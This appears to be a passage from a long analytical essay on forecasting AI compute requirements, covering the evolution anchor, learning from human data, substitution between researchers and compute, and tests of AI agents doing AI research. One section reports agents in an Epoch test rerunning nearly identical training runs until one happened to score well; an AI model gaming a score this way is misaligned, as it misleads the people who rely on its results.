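The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If each one's brain performed the 10^24 FLOP of Cotra's lifetime estimate, which covers 32 years, all human thought so far would come to about 10^35 FLOP. This overstates what people contributed to AI, since a great many of them died in childhood and nearly all their thoughts went unrecorded. The total is ten thousand times the ceiling for the AI field, so borrowing from people could in principle account for a very large saving in compute. But even if AI developers had to reproduce all that computation, they would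 need only a millionth of the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

This estimate counts the thinking people did but not the evolution of their brains. Including that evolution brings the total back to 10^41 by definition, and then nothing people build could count as evidence that they search better than evolution.

### Systems that learned without people

Systems that had no human examples are a better test. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017 in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It knew only the rules of Go, started with random moves, and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had learned from human games, so the result shows that borrowing from people was unnecessary, at least for Go.

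However, AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to reach that level. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 560 years to play that many. The rules of Go also gave DeepMind a perfect simulator and a clear winner for each game, neither of which exists for most of what people do.

Better algorithms can sometimes greatly reduce the amount of practice a system needs. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learned 26 video games from about two hours of play each. On the median game, it did slightly better than a human tester with about the same amount of practice. It used roughly 500 times less experience than DQN, an earlier DeepMind system with similar results. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and used it to predict what would happen next, so it replaced experience with extra computation.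 Here people did the outer loop's work and found a much better learner within a few years, and EfficientZero had no human gameplay to copy. But the games were simple, and people come to them with a lifetime of knowledge about ladders, enemies and falling objects that EfficientZero lacked.

Reasoning models are a mixed case. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked solutions by people. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But before the reinforcement learning began, DeepSeek had already trained the model on nearly 15 trillion tokens, mostly of human text. Reinforcement learning improved abilities that the model had learned from people, so the result doesn't show that a model could have acquired those abilities without human text.

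The evidence from these systems that human research can replace evolutionary search is therefore strongest in games, where developers can generate unlimited experience and score it reliably. It is much weaker for language and general knowledge, where AI's success has been most impressive and nearly all the training material came from people.

### The gap in experience

Models have not copied people's ability to learn quickly, so they have not copied everything important from people. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the upper estimate for a child.

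Part of this gap comes from what a child starts with. Cotra suggested that babies may be born with some sense of faces, the structure of language, simple physics and the fact that objects have edges. A network with random parameters has to learn all of this from its data. Cotra thought that even if researchers could build such knowledge into a model, they might need some trial and error to work out how, or the model might need extra early training to catch up.

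Word counts also leave out everything a child sees and touches. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its training text. This visual data may explain part of the difference, but blind children also learn to speak and reason with far fewer than 27 trillion words.

The gap is much smaller in computation than in words. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. The model reads far more words than a child hears, but it uses far less computation on each word than a brain does in the time it takes to hear one. A learner as efficient as a child would therefore reduce training computation by a little under three orders of magnitude, not the five that separate them in words. Such a learner would matter more where data are scarce, because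 a developer can buy more chips but can't buy a thousand times as many records of how people run a company for ten years.

The gap in experience weakens the claim that AI has already reproduced what evolution found, since fast learning is one of the main things evolution is supposed to have found. But it also weakens the borrowing objection, because it limits how much developers could have copied. Text records what people learned and how they behaved, but not the algorithm their brains used to learn. If models have become highly capable without that algorithm, advanced AI may not require the part of evolution's search that Cotra thought would be hardest to replace.

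### Where there was less to copy

If borrowing from humans explains much of AI's success, models should be weakest at things people do easily and rarely write down. Vision is a good candidate, because people can describe a picture but can't write out how they tell that one line passes behind another. Vision also evolved long ago, and Moravec observed in the 1980s that the oldest human skills were the hardest for machines to match.

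In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues found that today's models are weak at visual perception. We would expect this if the objection were right, but there are other possible explanations. Developers have put more effort into text than into images, and many models reduce an image to a coarse set of pieces before processing it, so fine details may be lost before any reasoning starts. The weakness also doesn't show that fixing it would take anything like the amount of computation evolution used.

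### Designs taken from brains

Developers have also borrowed from biology by copying parts of the brain's design. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and three colleagues listed several examples. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s, took features from recordings of single cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Experience replay, in which a system stores past events and learns from them again later, drew on theories of how the brain's memory systems work together. The idea of a neural network also came from biology.

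It is hard to say how much searching the borrowed ideas saved. Each one takes only a page or two to explain in a textbook, but even a short idea may take a very long time to find without a hint.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer to image recognition. Their model left out most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks, such as the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Trained on about a million pictures, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million pictures, it did as well or better. For this task, then, developers could replace the convolutional design, which was borrowed from the brain, by training on roughly one or two orders of magnitude more data. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the neural network itself, which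 may be the most valuable idea AI took from biology.

Researchers developed some of the most important AI methods with little guidance from the brain. Most neuroscientists doubt that brains use backpropagation in the form that computers do, and researchers designed the transformer to make translation software train faster on many chips at once. Researchers can evidently find good designs without copying them, though they also copy when they can.

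### Does copying count as a saving?

Whether to count progress borrowed from humans depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A compute forecast estimates how much computation developers will need, and they don't have to recreate text that already exists or brains that anyone can study. If copying means that a developer needs 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^41, the forecast should use the lower figure.

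In the extreme case, neuroscientists could work out exactly how the brain learns and programmers could implement it. The outer loop would then need almost no computation, and the requirement would drop to roughly the lifetime anchor. The saving would be real, but it would come from copying the solution evolution found rather than searching for a new one.

Savings from copying humans are weaker evidence about future progress than savings from better search. Suppose researchers have saved ten orders of magnitude of compute so far, six because models could learn from human text and four because people search better than natural selection. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real division.) If the remaining abilities are also well represented in text, the same ten orders may apply, and a search that took evolution 10^41 FLOP would take developers 10^31. If people have left no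 useful record of those abilities, only the four orders from better search apply, and developers would need 10^37.

The supply of material to copy can grow, however. Companies can record people as they work, collect new measurements of brains, or pay experts to write out their reasoning. This takes money and time, but very little computation. It works well for skills that experts can demonstrate in an afternoon. For skills that take years to show results, such as building a new field of research, the records accumulate only as fast as people can do the work.

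## Can researchers' thinking replace computation?

Human research uses computation too, because researchers usually have to run a new architecture or training method on chips to find out whether it works. Their advantage over blind search therefore depends partly on how many experiments they can replace with careful thought.

### What developers spend on experiments

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The final-run figure excludes "derisking runs", which prepare for a large training run.

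MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. All these figures measure money, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

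OpenAI's total was about ten times the cost of its final runs, which matches the low end of Byrnes's range of 10 to 100 full runs for a whole search. This ratio is also evidence against Pope's guess that tuning GPT-4 took less computation than training it, though OpenAI's 2024 experiments also served later models.

Knowing what has worked elsewhere can replace some experiments. A company behind the frontier can read about the leaders' methods, train on their models' output or learn that something is possible, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. MiniMax's figure fits this expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu think figures from three companies, each with a wide margin of error, are too few to settle the question.

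### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use four times (2^2) as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as much, because compute is a poor replacement for people. Inputs are called *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

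The usual formula assumes that σ stays constant whatever the mix of inputs:

**research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

*K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Start with one unit of each input and equal weights, so that research effort is 1. Then raise labour tenfold and leave compute alone. With hard substitution, σ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1:

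**[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10]^−1 = 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8**

With easy substitution, σ = 2, the inner exponent is ½:

**[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √10]^2 = 2.08^2 = 4.3**

Solving the same formula for *K* shows how much compute the larger team could give up without slowing down:

| | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Compute that 10 times the labour needs to match the original effort |
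|---|---|---|---|
| Hard substitution (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53% |
| Middle case (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 32 | 10% |
| Easy substitution (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 266 | None |

If substitution is hard, even an unlimited number of researchers would need half the original compute. If it is easy, four times as many researchers could work without any computers, which is implausible for machine learning. The formula is a convenient approximation near the mix of inputs that laboratories use, but it can give unrealistic results far from that mix.

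Adding researchers also leads to duplicated work. Models of research often allow for this by raising effort to a power λ below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ were 0.5, the tenfold increase in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 2.1 if substitution is easy and 1.3 if it is hard.

### Two estimates from the same data

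Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting the chips each laboratory was probably using. They looked at how the amount of compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

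The analysis uses two definitions of the compute input. The baseline model counts raw computation and gives σ = 2.58, which means that researchers' thinking and computation replace each other easily. The alternative counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more large experiments.

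The two answers differ because they depend on how the price of compute is measured. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The price of a FLOP was falling relative to wages, and buyers who spend a larger share on something that has become cheaper are using it to replace other things. But the largest models were growing so fast that the price of an experiment near their size was rising, and buyers who spend a larger share on something that has become more expensive probably can't do without it.

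Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, its size wouldn't affect either estimate. But a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the alternative model estimates the effect of an input that doesn't vary. Training compute also appears on both sides of that model's equation, which helps explain why it fits the data so closely.

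The baseline result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but this change moves the estimate from substitutes to complements. The 0.89 estimate is about one standard error below 1, so it is compatible with either. The data are therefore consistent with nearly everything from perfect complements to easy substitution.

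### How tight is the bottleneck?

If σ is below 1, more labour can raise the speed of research only up to a ceiling. With equal weights the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the original speed, and it rises very steeply as σ approaches 1:

| σ | Highest possible speed with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
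| 1 or more | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that the ceiling is probably low. They cited the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated that σ is 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, they wrote, progress from software alone would slow to a halt before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson disputed this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thought it reckless to apply economists' estimates of σ to changes of many orders of magnitude, because the estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. The estimates also describe adding more workers, not better ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory became as good as its best employee. The median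 answer was six times as fast.

Davidson also argued that businesses find new ways to work when one input becomes plentiful, so long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher. Researchers with limited compute could stop bad experiments early, design better ones or move to problems that need fewer experiments. They can also test an idea at a thousandth of full size, an option that a washing machine factory doesn't have.

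Davidson's most important argument is that the scarce input is experiments, and that compute matters because experiments use it. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A critic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the largest models grow to use whatever compute is available. Davidson replied that the largest training runs had grown faster than the supply of chips over ten years, so the world could run far fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

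This is good evidence against Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero. If large experiments and researchers were perfect complements, progress should have slowed as the experiments became scarcer. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because laboratories hired many more researchers over the same ten years, and progress might have been faster if each researcher could have run more large experiments.

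Davidson concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would hardly slow research until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. But under the formula, a thousand times the labour makes research about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83 and 32 times as fast at σ = 1, which is a larger difference than his conclusion suggests.

Scarce compute can hold research back even without imposing a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the middle case, σ = 1, and gives compute about two-thirds of the weight. Ten times the labour then speeds up research by only 10^(1/3), or 2.2 times. By the post's figures, this cuts the return to extra research effort to about a third, below the level needed for software progress to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The weight on compute can therefore matter as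 much as σ, and forecasters know little about either.

### Software has followed hardware

Carl Shulman has pointed out that advances in software have tended to follow growth in hardware. In image recognition, for example, researchers were already training convolutional networks with backpropagation in the late 1980s, but these networks took over the field only after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards made for video games, with far more labelled pictures than the earlier researchers had.

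One explanation is that researchers need hardware to discover things. With a thousandth of the compute, they could not have run the experiments that showed which network designs and training tricks worked. Another is that people had the ideas much earlier, and hardware later made them worth using. Both explanations limit how far thought can replace computation, but the second leaves more room for a clever shortcut, since the ideas came without large experiments.

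The effects of researchers' thinking and compute are hard to separate in the historical record because the number of AI researchers and the supply of chips grew at the same time. One proposal, from the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they achieve. This would measure the effect of compute directly, but laboratories would have to be willing to leave some teams short of chips.

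### Small experiments in place of large ones

Researchers rarely test an idea at full size. They train several small networks, measure how the error changes as the networks and their training grow, and extend the trend. For many kinds of network the trend is a smooth curve, called a *scaling law*:

**error = floor + a ÷ C^b**

*C* is training compute, the floor is error that no amount of training removes, and *a* and *b* are numbers researchers fit to the small runs. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's error on text from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

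Testing ideas in small experiments can save a great deal of computation. Suppose a developer tries each of 100 ideas in three runs, which use a hundred-thousandth, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the computation of a full run. All 300 runs together use 11 per cent of the computation of one full run. Testing every idea at full size would take 100 full runs, about 900 times as much computation. Whitfill and Wu's alternative model includes a parameter for this benefit but treats it as fixed. If researchers keep getting better at learning from small experiments, their thinking will replace computation in a way that Whitfill and Wu's σ doesn't measure.

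Mathematical reasoning can eliminate trials. The best step size for gradient descent normally changes as a network gets wider, so developers used to have to retune it on large models or guess. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues explained how to avoid this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Each unit in a network adds up signals from all the units in the previous layer. If that layer is 16 times as wide, weight changes of the same size that push in the same direction have 16 times the total effect. With common optimizers, dividing the step size for those weights by 16 cancels this effect, and similar corrections apply elsewhere in the network.

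After these corrections, the best settings for a small network are also close to the best for a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published version of GPT-3 at that size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much computation as the training. Some settings don't transfer in the same way, such as those that stop a network from memorising its data, which depend on how much data there is.

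Extrapolation fails most simply when two curves cross. In this invented example, design A looks better in both small experiments, but B improves slightly faster with scale:

| Training compute | Error above the floor, A | Error above the floor, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.56 | 0.53 |

A's lead shrinks from about 7 per cent to 5 per cent between the two small runs. If random variation between training runs is 2 or 3 per cent, researchers can't tell whether the lead is really shrinking, and they will probably discard the better design. The transformer is a real example of a design whose value small experiments understate, because its advantage over older networks grows with scale.

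A small experiment can also differ from a large one in a way that nobody has considered. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from a set of scaling laws that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. They concluded that the results differed partly because the earlier team had not adjusted the step-size schedule to the length of each run. They then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's Gopher, on more than four times as much text, and it performed better than Gopher with about the same computation. Developers had been training models that were too large for their data, and correcting this took careful thought as well as hundreds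 of experiments.

Some problems appear only at full size. When Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, its error spiked on about 20 occasions during the run, which had not happened with smaller versions. As models grow, their abilities can also change less smoothly than their error on text. In one test, a model had to judge whether a bet was wise without being misled by how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

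Reinforcement learning can be hard to test on a small scale for a similar reason. If a small model never solves a problem, it gets no reward to learn from, so a method that would work well on a larger model looks worthless.

Long tasks may be the worst case for a forecast that includes evolution. Researchers can use a smaller network in their experiments, but they can't shorten the task, so small experiments help least with the abilities that Cotra thought might need the longest horizons.

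### Giving the experiments to AI agents

AI agents offer a new way to study the question, because experimenters can give them a research problem with a fixed compute budget and record everything they do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

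Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, which uses up experiments without showing anything about the method.

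Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments went badly. The models therefore needed both an idea and the skill to make it work, and thousands of dollars' worth of trials did not make up for lacking the idea.

This makes insight and experiments look like complements, but the test doesn't measure σ, which would require Epoch to vary the compute budget. The comparison is also harsh on the agents, because SDPO was a success that people chose to publish, and many human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours would also have failed to find something as good.

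Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a wider range of research skills. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credits for GPU experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

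The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. In a second test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

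More compute would probably not have helped these agents much, since they left some of their resources unused. They lacked the judgement to see which small experiments were informative. Good researchers save compute by running small tests they can trust. A bad small test also uses little compute, but it leads researchers to abandon a good idea. The formula for σ doesn't capture this because it treats labour as a quantity, and much of the difference between researchers is in what they choose to try. However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

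Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) also found gaps in a test with more problems. It reports that five models, given 12 hours and access to H100 chips for experiments, fell below the target on a set of 25 machine learning research tasks.

Agents are much more useful when people choose the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

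The agents did best at work that keeps experiments going. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they were good at monitoring training runs but had a 75 per cent failure rate on complex code for running models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce important insights about pretraining. If that continues, the split in which people supply the insights and agents do the trial and error may not last long.

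It is hard to tell how much experimentation these agents save. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but that available compute had grown so much that nobody could isolate the agents' contribution. The agents may mainly have helped researchers run more experiments, which would speed up the search without reducing the computation it uses.

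Measurements of overall progress have the same problem. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. Even if compute had stayed fixed, we could infer little about σ from a factor of 1.9, because it is just under the ceiling of 2 for hard substitution and well within what is possible under easy substitution.

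These results may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities behind AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Thinking that runs on chips

Compute forecasts normally leave out the computation in researchers' brains because developers don't have to buy it. The amount is also modest. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, a thousand people each working 2,000 hours a year perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute estimated for training GPT-4.

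When AI agents do the thinking, developers have to buy the computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for running AI researchers, for their experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, although all three can use the same chips.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay. At the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume for renting chips, the same money would buy 800 to 1,600 GPU-hours of experiments. Two to four days of this spending would pay for everything Epoch gave each model to rediscover SDPO. Customer prices include a profit, so the agents probably use fewer GPU-hours than the same money would rent. But replacing experiments with more AI thinking reduces a laboratory's total computation only if the thinking uses less computation than the experiments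 would have.

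## Is evolution a sound basis for dating advanced AI?

Some critics accept that animal brains performed roughly 10^41 FLOP but think the number is useless for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Others defend it as an upper bound on the compute developers will need. Which view a forecaster takes can move the forecast by decades if it relies on evolution alone, but matters much less if evolution is one hypothesis among several.

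### Watts and operations

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) criticizes all forecasts of this kind through imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power developers have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. In his view, forecasters can graph available computing power but not the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how knowledge changes the amount of computing power required. He says evolution gives them only one data point on that relationship, for a process with no knowledge.

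Yudkowsky compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for that comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky expects AGI to differ just as much from brains in how it uses computation, and thinks comparing their computation looks reasonable only because people don't know how either uses it. One of his characters estimates that evolution used 10^43 operations in total. Yudkowsky calls this figure irrelevant to predicting when AGI will arrive, and predictably too high as an estimate of what AI needs, because the method appealed mainly to people who had no idea how to design a mind.

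Yudkowsky also tested the assumption that algorithms improve smoothly. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, a programmer using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match a professional Go player with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. Later work on transformers by Gundlach and colleagues supports him, since the transformer's advantage over older methods grows with scale, and so no fixed multiple of computation would let the older methods match it.

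Yudkowsky suggested a less bad way to use the biological numbers, as a scale with evolution's total computation at one end and that of a single brain at the other. In 1960, someone with unlimited computing power and no understanding of minds might have had to simulate all of evolution. He says, without deriving the figure, that gradient descent has since moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the brain, and that further knowledge should move it again. On this scale, the date depends on how quickly the search efficiency gain grows, and evolution's total is only the starting point.

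### A ceiling instead of a best guess

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends a more modest use of Cotra's report. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote it, but he concedes most of the criticisms. The model acts as if developers will train one enormous system by trial and error on very long tasks, which he thinks almost certainly won't happen. It also acts as if computation were the only obstacle. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra's leaves out influences that everyone can already see, such as the difficulty of collecting training data. Karnofsky therefore doesn't use it to find the likeliest year. He uses it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend:

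| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible | What developers could afford by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough in some scenarios, but not if long tasks matter |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Models ten times the size of a brain, trained on very long tasks |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% | As much computation as all animals in history |

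Karnofsky's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2060 is based only partly on computation. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which he would normally translate as a probability of 60 to 65 per cent. He lowered it to 50 because he puts some burden of proof on people who predict something so dramatic. He also takes into account the decades of new ideas that researchers will have had by 2060.

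The last row promises more than the model delivers. As Epoch AI summarises it, the model stops the fall in computing prices after six orders of magnitude and limits a training run to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. At Cotra's prices, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. If American GDP grows by 3 per cent a year from $21 trillion, 1 per cent of it will be about $2 trillion in 2100:

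**10^17 FLOP per dollar × 10^6 × $2 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^35 FLOP**

That is about two-millionths of the computation the animals did. The evolution anchor is potentially affordable only because the model also assumes that researchers can cut the requirement by up to five orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP. The largest affordable run is still five times too small for the anchor's median, but the distribution is so wide that the chance of affording the required compute is close to even. Karnofsky's ceiling therefore already includes a hundred-thousandfold reduction from human research.

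Karnofsky also responded to the comparison with watts, saying he would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if AI became systematically more capable as it used more power, if systems that used as much power as an insect had roughly an insect's abilities, and if nobody had a better measure. Computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions, since training a network with more of it usually reduces error by a predictable amount, while wasting electricity does not.

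This is a good reply to the claim that evolution's computation is irrelevant, but it doesn't justify 10^41 as a best guess. Scaling laws relate computation to performance for neural networks trained by gradient descent, but they don't provide a way to convert the operations of worms into those of a training run. Karnofsky accepted that people could reasonably reject the evolutionary total as a median, and relied only on the premise that humans can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. That premise supports treating the total as an upper bound, but doesn't establish how far below it the actual requirement lies.

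Yudkowsky objected that the estimate is an upper bound only if a developer who used that much compute would succeed. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character complained that an estimate can't be both unreliable as a ceiling and predictably too high. Yudkowsky saw some merit in this and separated his two claims. He argued that the method provided very little information about dates, and he believed on other grounds that Cotra's dates were too late.

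Today's models have gone far beyond GPT-4 while keeping neural networks, gradient descent and the transformer. Strictly, this doesn't refute the guess, since developers also changed the architecture and added much more reinforcement learning. For example, many large models now use mixture-of-experts, in which each input passes through only part of the network. Yudkowsky had cited it as a technique that would cut costs if it worked, though he didn't expect it to. But a forecaster only needed researchers to be able to build something better from the GPT architecture without starting over, and so far they have.

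### Which designs would a developer search?

Jennifer Lin's 2022 review of Cotra's report raises a harder problem for the ceiling. To repeat evolution's search, a developer with 10^41 FLOP would need a simulated world and also a search space, the set of designs the search can consider. Evolution's search space included every brain that some change to an animal's DNA could have produced, and nobody knows how to write down an equivalent for a computer. Ahuja and Schmidt quote Lin's list of features that set brains apart from the algorithms of 2020: signals travel backwards as well as forwards through complicated wiring, the rules for how the brain's state changes from moment to moment are more elaborate, and the wiring itself changes during life.

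The developer might choose a search space too narrow to include whatever makes brains work, or one so broad that no feasible search would find it among the failures. Lin proposed estimating the size of a suitable space and then calculating how much compute different algorithms would need to search it. The compute needed to check every design could serve as an upper limit.

That limit would be far too high to use. If one trial takes 10^24 FLOP, as much as a human childhood, 10^41 FLOP allows 10^17 trials, enough to check every combination of about 56 yes-or-no choices. Engineers had already narrowed the search space for the Evolved Transformer to networks built from standard parts, and it still held about 7 × 10^115 designs. Checking them all at 10^24 FLOP each would take almost 10^140 FLOP. A developer therefore needs a space in which small improvements lead towards good designs. Natural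 selection may have had such a space because genomes had been evolving for so long before the first neuron appeared.

A commenter on Lin's post, *a review of the bio anchors report*, summed up the disagreement as different estimates of the chance that the brain has some special ingredient outside current algorithms that an imitation of evolution would miss, even with 10^44 FLOP. Lin seemed to put that chance at 50 per cent and Cotra at about 10 per cent, while the commenter thought 5 per cent was generous. Lin agreed with this description and added that people who expect a large special ingredient may not be persuaded by the rest of Cotra's calculation.

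Lin is right about how much depends on it. Cotra's model gives transformative AI a 78 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, with 10 per cent of the weight reserved for the case in which none of the six hypotheses allows enough computation. Changing only that reserve, and assuming that the reserved case never succeeds this century, gives:

| Chance that no hypothesis is enough | Chance of transformative AI before 2100 |
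|---|---|
| 5% (the commenter) | 82% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 78% |
| 50% (Lin) | 43% |

At Lin's figure, the forecast has no median date this century.

Lin's objection identifies a gap in the argument for an upper bound. Evolution succeeded with designs encoded in DNA, but spending the same computation on different designs might not. Even so, 50 per cent looks too high today. Since 2022, developers have used descendants of the architectures available in 2020 to build models that contribute to mathematical research and find ways to attack web browsers without human help. Those architectures evidently led to much more than a sceptic would have expected. The possibility of a missing ingredient is more serious for abilities that models still lack, such as learning from as little experience as a child needs.

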